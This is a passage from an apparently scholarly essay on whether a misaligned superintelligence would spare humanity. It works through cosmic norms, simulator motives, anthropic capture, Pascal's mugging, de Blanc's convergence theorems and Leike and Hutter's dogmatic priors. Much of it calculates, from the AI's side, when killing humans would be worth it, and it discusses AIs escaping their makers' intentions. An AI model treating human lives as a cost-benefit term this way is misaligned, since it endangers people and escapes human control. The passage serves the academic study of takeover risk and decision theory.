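Cancellation is exact if the agent has no information that distinguishes the two cases. But it must be nearly exact to leave the agent free to do what it likes. With *p* at 10⁻³ and *G* at 10⁻¹⁰, a *q*₁ of 0.01 would have to match *q*₂ to within 10⁻⁷, or one part in 100,000. Suppose the agent knows of an argument that would raise *q*₁ by 0.01 if it were sound, and gives the argument a credence of only 10⁻⁴. That raises *q*₁ by 10⁻⁶, ten times the break-even difference.

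Weak arguments on the other side have just as much influence. If *q*₂ is greater than *q*₁ by 10⁻⁶, the agent has a reason to kill humans that is ten times stronger than its interest in their resources. Because the agent gives up little by sparing humans, its decision depends almost entirely on whether it thinks a more powerful being would favor sparing them or killing them, so the small sacrifice does not by itself make them safe.

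However, beings that would punish the agent for sparing humans might not be exactly as likely as beings that would punish it for killing them. Most imaginable beings have goals unrelated to humans and add little to either probability. A simulator testing how well AIs capture starlight, for example, would hardly fail one for leaving less than a billionth of it uncaptured. A being that punished the agent for sparing humans would usually have to be hostile to them in particular, or rank many AIs and keep only the very best, so that even tiny losses counted. A being that punished it for killing them would only have to care about people, or about AIs turning on their makers. Such concerns seem more common, at least among beings that evolved or were designed by beings that did. But humans are the only species we know of that has evolved them, and these beings might have nothing in common with us.

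### Cosmic norms

Bostrom offers a broader reason to expect a more powerful being to favour some kinds of conduct over others. He suggests that the cosmos as a whole may have norms, as clubs and countries do. Very advanced beings might come to want similar things, perhaps through careful reflection or good advice from AI. Beings with different aims might still agree on rules by dealing with one another or by predicting what the others would do. Even enemies can favour the same norm, as when two countries at war both wish that someone strong enough would make them stop.

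The prudential reason to respect such norms is that the host might treat us better or worse depending on how we behave. Bostrom also gives several moral reasons. Morality might partly consist of these norms, and older and wiser beings might know more about it than we do. We might also owe others some deference. He compares this to sharing a train sleeping compartment with several people who all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it.

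Bostrom calls a superintelligence that respects these norms a "good cosmic citizen." It would cooperate broadly and pursue its own projects with only the share of resources the norms allow. He expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what the norms are and why it should follow them. But he notes that it would act on the moral reasons only if it had moral motives. An agent that wants only to make paperclips has just the prudential reasons, which are the ones included in the threshold.

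The norms might not protect humans. Bostrom presumes that good citizens respect the interests of other members of their community, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would not count as members. In their view, powerful entities deal with each other for benefits they can verify, not for honour, and humans are not smart enough to belong to that group, so an AI that killed humans would not get a reputation as a traitor. Human societies are a partial counterexample, because people have made laws to protect infants and animals, who cannot bargain. But they made those laws out of sympathy, which other powerful beings may lack, and they still raise and kill billions of chickens a year.

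Bostrom's appendix includes a case in which the host would prefer a misaligned AI. If most of the host's members are AIs that escaped their makers' intentions, and such failures nearly always produce the same goal, the host would welcome another AI with that goal, regardless of the effect on its makers. If the failures produce many competing goals that all demand vast resources, the host may prefer that humans succeed in aligning their AI. Bostrom thinks the host probably cares more about a new AI's willingness to cooperate than about its goals. This gives the agent a reason not to be aggressive towards the host, but only an indirect reason to be kind to humans.

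*God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (Cannon, 2024) gives the idea a religious reading that more clearly favours humans. Cannon is a Mormon and a transhumanist, someone who hopes that technology will take humanity beyond its present limits, and he holds that the cosmic host is God in function if not in name. He argues that intelligences of roughly equal power tend to cooperate, and that cooperation at its fullest is practically indistinguishable from compassion, so a community of superintelligences would probably be more compassionate than we are. In his retelling of the Bible, God also opposes a would-be god who raises itself above others, and an AI that seized a planet would fit that description.

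His argument about cooperation depends on the parties having roughly equal power, which humans and a superintelligence do not have. It gives some reason to expect superintelligences to treat each other well, but showing that they would also protect the weak takes a further step. One possible step is that each superintelligence might someday meet something stronger, and so would want a general rule that the strong spare the weak. This doesn't settle whether they would actually reach such a bargain.

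### The assumptions behind cosmic norms

One reader of Bostrom's draft has ordered its assumptions so that each depends on the ones before it. The first is that advanced beings are rational in some sense we can reason about. The second is that some of them can coordinate across vast distances. The third is that they have stable preferences about what happens far away. The fourth is that some of those preferences give others a moral or prudential reason to comply. The fifth is that a superintelligence can discover these preferences.

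The step that assumes the host is rational may be the most secure. The host consists by definition of beings whose preferences dominate on the largest scale, and a being could hardly achieve that without being good at getting what it wants, though it need not share our ideas of what is reasonable or fair. This reasoning applies even if, as the astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues, human-like intelligence is an accident of our evolution and other lineages do not tend towards it. Octopuses, for example, are clever and dexterous but have never developed advanced technology.

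Coordination looks harder because a message takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, and neither side of a treaty can see what the other is doing deep inside its own territory. Civilizations might avoid the delay by working out what others would agree to, but that works best among beings that think alike. If one party is strong enough to impose its rules on everyone, the result is domination rather than a norm. The agent would still have a prudential reason to obey, but most of Bostrom's moral reasons would be weaker.

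Advanced beings might also not care what happens elsewhere. Some could be hiding from each other. Others might shut down for billions of years until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy, and wake only to defend what they own. The futurist John Smart has proposed that advanced civilizations refuse to contact younger ones because contact would make the younger ones all develop in the same way. If he is right, the host would have a strong preference about young civilizations but would act on it only by leaving them alone.

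A superintelligence could surpass us most easily in discovering the norms, but reasoning alone might not be enough because some norms are conventions. Nobody can work out from first principles which side of the road a foreign country drives on. Bostrom lists several ways cosmic norms might divide influence, including one vote per civilization, one vote per joule of energy, and extra votes for those who arrived first. An agent could understand every option and still not know which one the host had adopted.

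Suppose the agent gives each rung a credence of 0.5, assuming that the ones below it hold. The whole ladder then gets 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Suppose it also gives a credence of 0.5 to a host existing, 0.1 to the norms protecting humans, 0.02 to the norms requiring their removal, and 1 in 10,000 to the host enforcing the norms here. The expected benefit of sparing humans is then 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.08 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. That is more than 200 times what the agent would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight, but only about an eighth of its expected loss if surviving humans add one in a million to its risk of losing everything. Doubts about the ladder therefore do not defeat Bostrom's argument when restraint means giving up almost nothing, but they can when restraint carries even a small risk.

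### What simulators might want

Simulators can enforce their preferences much more easily than distant civilizations can, so their motives matter more to the agent. The most hopeful suggestion is that they are testing whether AIs cooperate. Several people have argued online that any civilization able to build a superintelligence would first run many trial versions in simulations. An AI that might be in such a trial should behave well, and it could not safely conspire with other AIs because they might be working for the testers. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes how one of the first generally intelligent AIs might reason this way. If it expected people to simulate many simple AIs like itself, it would conclude that most such AIs are simulated, and the risk of being switched off would give it a reason to do what the simulators want.

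In this case it is clear which way the credence should push the AI, because people who test an AI presumably want to survive it. It is less clear who could run the test. The AI's makers would have the right motive, but a superintelligence could soon rule out any simulation they were able to build. A far more advanced civilization could build one that the AI could not rule out, but it might also be able to read the AI's intentions from its code, and then it would not need a test. The argument is therefore strongest if even a very advanced civilization has to run an AI to find out what it will do.

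Hanson (2001) gives quite different advice in *How To Live In A Simulation*, based on why people make simulations today. Many are for entertainment. He imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, which someone from the future attends for one night. A simulated guest has no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation includes neither retirement nor Ethiopia. The guest should instead keep the visitor amused, since the simulation may stop when the visitor gets bored.

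No one can know that they are at that particular party. Hanson argues that the possibility of being simulated should still influence a decision if the possible simulations, on average, favor the same choice, and he thinks they do. He thinks many simulations would be short and would fill distant places with crude imitations of people, so he advises living more for today and caring less about others. He also advises being entertaining, trying to take part in pivotal events, and keeping famous people interested in you. If simulators like to reward and punish, he recommends living a life they would praise, though he doubts that anyone who enjoys playing God would put much emphasis on humility. Bostrom, by contrast, considers humility the proper attitude towards the host.

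For a superintelligence, this advice could favour either choice. Destroying humanity would be dramatic, but Hanson also warns that a simulation might end soon after its most interesting event and suggests trying to keep such events from finishing. The agent could do that by letting humans live and resist for as long as possible, which would save their lives but would not be good for them. Hanson also told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he doubts he is simulated, because people today spend very little time simulating ordinary farmers or foragers and he doubts that people in the future will be that interested in us.

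The simulator could also be a superintelligence. *Our Reality*, an online essay, proposes that a "paperclip maximizer" is simulating us. The term usually means an AI that wants only paperclips, but the essay uses it for an AI that gathers as many resources as it can for some other goal. Such an AI would expect to meet rivals as it expanded. It could simulate many evolved species up to the moment when they build a superintelligence, to learn what its rivals are likely to want, how much of its resources to put into weapons, and with whom it might trade. The essay predicts that the simulation will end or restart once humans lose control to an AI or make sure they never build one.

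This simulator wants accurate data and has no interest in rewarding good behavior, so it would end the simulation whether the agent killed humans or spared them, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ would be about equal. *Our Reality* argues that running a real superintelligence would be dangerous, and that simulating only the species that builds it would be safer and take fewer resources. An agent that is already superintelligent therefore has some evidence against the hypothesis that it is in such a simulation. The essay also lists other reasons to doubt this hypothesis, such as that superintelligences might be able to predict each other without simulations, or might be so rare that they never expect to meet.

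To combine these motives, the agent can multiply its credence in each by the difference between *q*₁ and *q*₂, then add the results. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| Purpose of the simulation | Credence | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | Credence × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AIs for cooperation | 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 0 | +5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Training human minds, as in Habdank's doctrine | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 0 | +0.09 × 10⁻⁵ |
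| Learning about rival superintelligences | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Entertainment | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.04 | −2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Selecting the AI that wastes least | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about +2.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the agent would spare humans even if it lost a thousand times more than 10⁻¹⁰ by doing so. But the probability that simulators who want entertainment would punish it for sparing humans is a guess, and raising that guess from 0.04 to 0.07 lowers the total to about −0.4 × 10⁻⁵, which gives the agent a reason to kill humans. This choice does not clearly meet Hanson's condition that the possible simulations support the same act.

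### The value of waiting

Bostrom suggests that a civilization unsure of what the host thinks is right could keep its resources in reserve until it hears from the host or comes closer to the host's level of understanding. An agent that can't tell what a more powerful being would prefer could likewise spare humans for now, since it could kill them later but couldn't bring them back.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 10⁻³ in a being that could punish it. The being is equally likely, in the agent's view, to be a protector of humans, who would punish it for killing them with probability 0.1, or an enemy of humans, who would punish it for sparing them with the same probability. Both *q*₁ and *q*₂ are then 0.05, so the threshold gives no reason for restraint. If the agent kills humans now, its expected loss from punishment is 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Now suppose that waiting a year would lose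 it 10⁻¹⁰ and give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning which kind of being it faces. Knowing this would let it avoid the punishment, so waiting reduces its expected loss from punishment by 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 500 times the loss from waiting.

The agent should keep waiting until its chance of learning the answer in the coming year falls below about two in a million. Even a perfect balance between protectors and enemies can therefore protect humans for a while. Waiting protects them only if a hostile being would forgive the delay and the agent has some chance of learning the answer, which it would not have with simulators who never reveal anything. The protection would not last as long if each year of delay carried a real danger to the agent.

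### Anthropic capture

How much a possible simulator influences an agent also depends on the agent's goals. In anthropic capture, an AI that thinks it may be simulated does what it expects its simulators to reward. Casper explains why this should work much better on an AI with a satiable goal, which limited resources can satisfy almost completely, than on one with an insatiable goal.

An AI might be able to take a billion galaxies for itself, or keep one and leave the rest to humans. It gives some credence to being in a simulation whose operators would switch it off if it took everything but would let it have one simulated galaxy if it shared. If its goal is insatiable and each galaxy is worth as much as the last, taking everything is worth a billion galaxies in base reality and nothing in the simulation, while sharing is worth one galaxy in either. It will share only if its credence in being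 in base reality is below one in a billion. An AI with a satiable goal might get 99 percent of all it could ever want from one galaxy. It gives up at most 1 percent by sharing, so it will share if its credence in being in the simulation is above 1 percent.

An AI gives up much less by sparing only Earth, so both kinds of AI become easier to influence. The table shows the minimum credence in such simulators at which each AI would hold back.

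| What the AI gives up in base reality | Insatiable goal | Satiable goal |
|---|---|---|
| All but one of a billion galaxies | 0.999999999 | 0.01 |
| A ten-billionth of its resources | 0.09 | About 10⁻¹² |

The 0.09 figure assumes generous simulators. A ten-billionth of a billion galaxies is a tenth of a galaxy, and a whole simulated galaxy is worth ten times that. If the simulators offered only one star system, the AI with the insatiable goal would need odds of about ten billion to one that it was simulated. It would bet on base reality because nearly everything it could gain is there. The AI with the satiable goal can get most of what it wants in either place, so it mainly tries to avoid losing that.

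All of this assumes that success inside a simulation counts toward the AI's goal. An AI that wants real paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones and loses nothing if someone switches the simulation off, so *L* is zero wherever the simulators have power over it. Such an AI would act as if it were in base reality, even if its goal were satiable, unless the simulators could offer it something outside the simulation.

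Bostrom thinks human values are quite satiable, since we would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a one percent chance of a hundred. He suggests that giving a superintelligence a highly satiable goal might be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes. But an AI with a satiable goal could still have reason to kill humans. An AI that wanted exactly a million paperclips could make them quickly, then use a galaxy's resources to guard and recount them. If humans threatened its paperclips even slightly, it would still have some reason to kill them.

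Anthropic capture also makes an AI act on its best guess about what its simulators want, which helps humans only if it guesses that the simulators want humans protected. Casper gives the example of an AI that is meant to make people happy and might do so by forcibly stimulating their brains. If it believed that human simulators would switch it off for this, it would look for a way to make people happy without coercion. But if an AI believed that its simulators wanted to watch a spectacular war, it would have a reason to start one.

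Casper adds that the belief may fade if the simulators never seem to intervene. Suppose the AI starts with a credence of 0.02 in simulators who would have a 10 percent chance of visibly intervening each year. After 50 years without a visible intervention, its credence in them falls to about 0.0001, far below the 0.01 at which it would share the galaxies. But simulators who act only against AIs that misbehave would leave a well-behaved one alone, so the same 50 years would not lower its credence in them.

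## When the promised stakes have no limit

So far, the most the agent could lose was its own future, which it valued at 1. A simulator or a god might be able to offer or threaten much more, and a stranger who claims such powers can name any figure he likes. If the agent's utility has no limit, then for any credence above zero, some figure is large enough to make up for how small the credence is.

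### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger says he has powers from outside this universe and will use them to save 10³⁰ lives if the agent gives him five dollars. The agent assigns this claim a credence of 10⁻²⁰. If it values every life equally, its expected gain is 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives, so it should pay. The stranger could also demand that the agent kill everyone on Earth. About 8 billion people would die, and the agent would still expect a net gain of about 2 billion lives.

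Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. In his version, a man demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, the tower is 7.6 trillion threes high, and the four-arrow number is far larger. Yudkowsky imagines a credence with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that credence leaves it practically unchanged.

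The many-gods objection again works only if opposite possibilities cancel almost exactly, and here 3↑↑↑↑3 multiplies any remaining difference. One reader of Yudkowsky's post saw no reason why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more likely. Another answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and even a slight difference is enough for the mugger's argument. Yudkowsky adds that a human would laugh and walk away, but nothing in the code of an AI that strictly maximized expected utility would make it do the same.

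*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with an offer, so a policy of refusing threats would not help. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. The wallet holds 10 livres. Pascal gives a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would bring 20,000, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much. As long as Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the offer grows, a larger offer gives him no more reason to accept.

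The mugger then claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however large, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. His mistake is that his credence no longer depends on the size of the offer. If his 10 livres are worth one happy day, a promise of 10¹⁶ happy days makes the exchange fair. The mugger promises 10¹⁸, which is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal gives him the wallet.

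The mugger does not need to claim magical powers either. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, describes a man in a pub who asks for a pint of beer. He appeals only to plausible facts about how many people may live in the distant future and to the minute chance that an everyday act affects them all.

### Short descriptions of enormous numbers

The universal prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, can handle the stranger who promises 10³⁰ lives. A credence of 10⁻³⁰ corresponds to about 100 bits. Fully describing a world outside ours, its laws and the stranger's motives would probably take more, so the agent's credence of 10⁻²⁰ was too high. Yudkowsky makes this point about Bostrom's version in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He would give less than one in 10¹⁸ to the claim that a random person has such powers, so a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days does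 not trouble him.

The defence fails when the stranger names a larger number. The description would have to be at least 332 bits long to offset a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and that length is still believable. It would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to offset a promise of ten to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, but the words "ten to the power of ten to the power of a hundred" fit on one line. If adding an arrow in Yudkowsky's notation takes ten bits, the credence falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of lives goes from 7.6 trillion to an exponential tower of 7.6 trillion threes.

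The prior could also penalize hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute, as Yudkowsky considered in 2007. He called this a hack and doubted that explanations requiring more computation are less likely. Such a prior would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less computation than real galaxies. An agent with this prior might refuse the mugger but become nearly certain that it lives in a simulation that takes little computation to run.

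### Expected utility that does not converge

An agent can have this problem even if no stranger makes it an offer. Its list of hypotheses already includes a world in which someone kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people if it moves its left arm, and others in which someone saves even more. To calculate the expected utility of moving its arm, it has to include every such hypothesis in the sum.

Suppose the first hypothesis has probability ½ and a payoff of 2, the second has probability ¼ and a payoff of −4, the third has probability ⅛ and a payoff of 8, and so on. Multiplying each probability by its payoff gives 1, −1, 1, −1, repeating, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If the payoffs grew faster, the total would swing more and more widely. Listing the hypotheses in a different order could give a different result, and nothing makes one order correct.

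De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that this happens to a class of agents. Each agent considers every computable hypothesis that fits what it has observed and gives each one a positive probability. These probabilities must stay above some positive computable function, as they do under priors like Solomonoff's. If the agent's utility function is computable and has no limit, the expected utility of any act it hasn't yet tried does not converge.

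His proof uses numbers that grow too fast for any program to keep up with:

1. List all computer programs, and let *B*(*j*) be the largest number that any of the first *j* programs outputs. No computable function can stay ahead of *B* forever, since the program for that function would itself be on the list.
2. For each program on the list, construct a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen, but in which the next act brings a gain or loss at least as large as the program's output.
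3. Such a hypothesis is only slightly longer than the program, so a computable function limits how improbable it can be.
4. *B* exceeds that function infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a payoff large enough to make up for their improbability, and each adds a term of size 1 or more to the sum. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result from single acts to policies, which specify what an agent will do in every situation. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. An agent that chooses by expected utility could then not compare killing humans with sparing them, because both would have an undefined value.

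The later theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this his most questionable assumption and compares such an agent to a person who cares about seeing their family but not about the family itself. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that wants real paperclips, although he thinks the argument might generalize. He also suggests that the agent could use an uncomputable utility function or consider fewer hypotheses, but thinks limiting utility may be the simplest solution.

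### Dogmatic priors

Invented threats can also control an agent whose utility has a limit. Leike and Hutter proved this for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). AIXI receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and Leike and Hutter scale the total to stay between 0 and 1 too. For any rule that a program could follow, such as never leaving a certain room, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI obey the rule for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from obeying.

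Leike and Hutter do this by giving great weight to one hypothesis. Under it, the world behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect as long as AIXI obeys, but gives it zero reward forever once it disobeys. They call this outcome hell. If AIXI gives the hell hypothesis a credence of 0.99, its expected reward for leaving the room is at most 0.01, even if every other hypothesis predicts the maximum reward of 1 for leaving. If it expects a reward of 0.02 from staying, it stays.

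AIXI never finds out that the hell hypothesis is wrong, because only disobedience could test it. While AIXI obeys, the hypothesis predicts the same observations as its rivals, so Bayes' rule leaves the credence at 0.99. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to guess a series of binary digits and keeps following a rule that gets every third digit right, even though guessing at random would get half of them right.

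By one measure, the prior does not have to be very strange. A language for writing hypotheses that builds in this threat puts ordinary hypotheses at a disadvantage of only about seven bits. Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one by measuring how easily languages can simulate each other, which failed because the stable distribution over languages he was looking for does not exist.

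These threats don't always work. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent ignores threats to later rewards if it cares only about its next one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for a different class of priors and adds that AIXI breaks the rule if it expects very little reward from obeying, because it then has little to lose.

The same construction works for any rule, including one that requires the agent to spare humans or one that requires it to kill them. A punisher who acts only against disobedience could therefore make the agent do either, and in both cases the agent would see no punishment while it obeyed. So if the agent spares humans for a long time and isn't punished, it has no evidence that killing them would bring punishment. It needs some other reason to give one punisher more credence than its opposite, such as an argument about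 what simulators are likely to want.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats a proposal to make the agent explore. With Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its credence and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with a credence of 0.99 in hell would soon pick a different hypothesis, leave the room and discover that nothing happens. But Leike and Hutter warn that such an agent takes actions it considers likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If hell were real, the agent could not go back and use what it had learned, and if the rule protects humans, the agent would have to kill them to test it.

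### Bounded utility

If every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, a credence of 10⁻²⁰ can change an act's expected utility by at most 10⁻²⁰. In the earlier example, the agent valued the gain from killing humans at 10⁻¹⁰, ten billion times as much. The stranger could not change that decision even by promising 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, since no outcome is worth more than 1.

Some goals naturally have such a limit. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that a human brain has a finite number of neurons and so a finite number of possible states. That number is tiny compared with 3↑↑↑3, so if a mugger offered to save 3↑↑↑3 people, nearly all of them would be exact duplicates of others. Someone who doesn't value duplicates can't get unlimited value from human lives, although the mugger could offer to save larger minds.

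Other goals have no such limit. To adopt one, a maximizer that values every paperclip equally would have to start valuing each additional paperclip less, which is a mistake by its present standards. It might accept the change because, given de Blanc's theorem, it has no better way to choose, but the theorem does not determine where the limit should be.

A limit also makes the agent very cautious when things are going well. Suppose its resources already give it 0.999 of the maximum. An offer to multiply those resources by a trillion could add at most 0.001, so the agent would refuse it if accepting raised its risk of losing everything by more than one in 1,000.

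Its choices may also depend on places it can never affect. Suppose an agent wants gardens to exist, no matter where, and values *x* gardens at *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), which approaches 1 as *x* grows. It can plant one garden for certain or take a 10 percent chance of planting 100.

| Gardens that already exist elsewhere | Gain from one certain garden | Expected gain from the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
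| 0 | 0.5 | 0.099 | The certain garden |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000091 | The gamble |

The agent has to find out how many gardens there are in other galaxies before it can decide what to plant here. If it cares about the whole universe, its uncertainty about older civilizations can affect its choices even if those civilizations never learn that it exists.

Even when utility has a limit, an agent may have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies versions of AIXI that can have almost any utility function, and shows that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. In one of its examples, an agent should act at some point but always does better by waiting one more step. Such an agent might get a utility of 1 − 1/*t* for acting at step *t* and 0 for never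 acting. Its utility never exceeds 1, but it has no best policy because acting one step later is always better.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another remedy is to treat every probability below some cutoff as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the cutoff at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because men of that age did not worry about dying that day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a cutoff of about one in two quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. That would rule out the stranger's claim, if its credence is 10⁻²⁰, and narrowly rule out the offer made to Bostrom's Pascal. Nicholas Smith argues that rational choice doesn't require infinite precision, so for every decision there is some probability small enough to ignore.

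If the agent ignores probabilities below a cutoff, its answer depends on how it divides up the possibilities. Suppose the cutoff is 10⁻⁹ and the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ to a simulator who would punish it. That is above the cutoff, so the agent should take the simulator seriously. But if it lists 10,000 equally likely reasons why the simulator might punish it, each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and the agent ignores them all. Repeated risks cause a similar problem. An agent that takes a 10⁻¹⁰ risk of disaster ten billion times, ignoring it each time, has a 63 percent chance of disaster.

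Petra Kosonen shows that people can also exploit an agent that uses a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and the agent prefers a 1.5-in-a-million chance of a galaxy to a dollar. It holds a ticket that gives it this chance if a coin lands heads. Its overall chance is then 0.75 in a million, so it considers the ticket worthless and will pay a cent to swap it for one that pays a dollar on heads. If the coin lands heads, the first ticket's chance of a galaxy rises to 1.5 in a million, and the agent pays another cent to get that ticket back. It now has the ticket it started with and is two cents poorer. It could avoid this by committing to one ticket before the toss, but then it would have to stick to a choice it no longer agreed with.

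### The leverage penalty

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky builds on a suggestion by Hanson to try a remedy that changes the agent's beliefs but not its utility. If the lives of *N* people depend on one person's decision, nearly everyone in that world is one of the *N* rather than the person deciding. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore put its chance of being the one who decides at about 1 in *N*. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and adds it to the usual penalty for complexity.

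In the first example, suppose the agent's credence in the stranger's powers and honesty is 10⁻²⁰ before it considers its own special position. The penalty multiplies this by 10⁻³⁰, giving 10⁻⁵⁰, and the expected gain falls from 10¹⁰ lives to 10⁻²⁰ of a life. A bigger promise doesn't raise the expected gain, because the penalty grows in proportion to the number of lives.

The penalty also makes some truths impossible to believe. Suppose the stranger promises to save *N* lives, where *N* is ten to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, and then opens a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. Yudkowsky estimates that everything a person sees and hears in a century could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most ten to the power of 10²⁶. That evidence is far too weak to overcome a penalty of 1 in *N*, so the agent would remain sure that the stranger could not keep his promise. The agent would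 also have to reject a well-tested new theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number *N*, because people alive today would then have too much influence over the future.

Yudkowsky found a partial answer. Suppose the agent's credence is 1/*N* and it then sees something a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest than if not. Its credence rises to about a billion divided by *N*, which is still practically zero. But with *N* lives at stake, the expected gain is a billion lives, so the agent pays. It therefore responds in proportion to the evidence, although it never believes what the evidence suggests. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspicious and "overly clever," but had no better proposal.

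A commenter then described a mugger who gets around the penalty. This "Lord of the Matrix" runs an enormous number of simulated civilizations one after another and makes the same offer to a few people in each. For five dollars, he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next *N* simulations. The penalty is based on the assumption that hardly anyone can affect *N* others. In this world perhaps one person in a billion can, because many people can each be responsible for one speck in the same later simulation. The penalty is then only a factor of about a billion, and the offer is still worth *N* specks.

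Other commenters objected that the agent's difficulty in making decisions should not determine its beliefs about the universe. Yudkowsky replied that the penalty would be correct in at least one coherent picture of reality, in which each possible universe has a fixed amount of existence to divide among everything in it. That shows the penalty is consistent, but gives little reason to think it is correct.

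### The choice between reckless and timid

Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows why every remedy has a drawback. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

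Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three faults. On a *reckless* theory, every exchange in this series is an improvement, so the last ticket is better than the certain year. On a *timid* theory, at least one exchange is not an improvement, even though it offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk. On an *intransitive* theory, each exchange is an improvement but the whole series is not, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

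An agent with bounded utility is timid, because at some point ten times as many years add almost no utility. An agent that ignores probabilities below a cutoff is also timid, because one of the exchanges takes the probability below the cutoff. The leverage penalty lowers the agent's credence in large promises, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because Beckstead and Thomas ask what the agent should prefer once the probabilities are fixed.

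Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, thinks we should accept the reckless conclusion. A fanatical agent prefers even a tiny chance of a large enough good to the certainty of a modest one. Wilkinson's main argument resembles the devil's offers. If a large enough increase in the reward always makes up for a slight fall in its probability, a long series of such exchanges leads to fanaticism. He argues that people who refuse one of these exchanges must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or sometimes change their ranking of two gambles when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number. He also argues that their ranking must depend on remote events nobody can now affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt, much as the gardener's choice depended on other galaxies.

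Wilkinson also describes an agent that knows studying ancient India would lead it to prefer the riskier option, whatever it learned. He thinks the agent should prefer that option even without studying, but an agent that rejects fanaticism often can't. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither this argument nor the one from remote events persuasive. He shows that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions of those principles might still support it.

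Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* defends a middle position, which a summary of the paper calls permissivism. On this view, an agent's preferences can be incomplete, so it may prefer neither the certain good nor the tiny chance of an enormous one. It can then refuse the mugger without claiming that paying would be irrational. Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) goes further. It compares decision theory to a tool that people may put down when it gives bad results, as they did without it for most of history. But an AI that chooses by expected utility would need another way to make decisions, and its designers would have to decide how large a value has to be before it switches.

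### What remains of the simulators' influence

A good remedy would stop the agent from obeying the stranger without making it ignore simulators it has some reason to expect. Suppose that killing humans gains the agent 10⁻¹⁰ of the value of its whole future, as before. It also adds 10⁻⁶ to the chance that a simulator takes that future away. A stranger promises 10³⁰ lives if the agent kills humans, and the agent's credence that he will keep his promise is 10⁻²⁰.

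| Remedy | The stranger's promise | The simulators' influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Negligible | The agent spares humans |
| Cutoff of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | None | The agent spares humans |
| Cutoff of one in 10,000 | None | None |
| Leverage penalty | Negligible | The agent spares humans |
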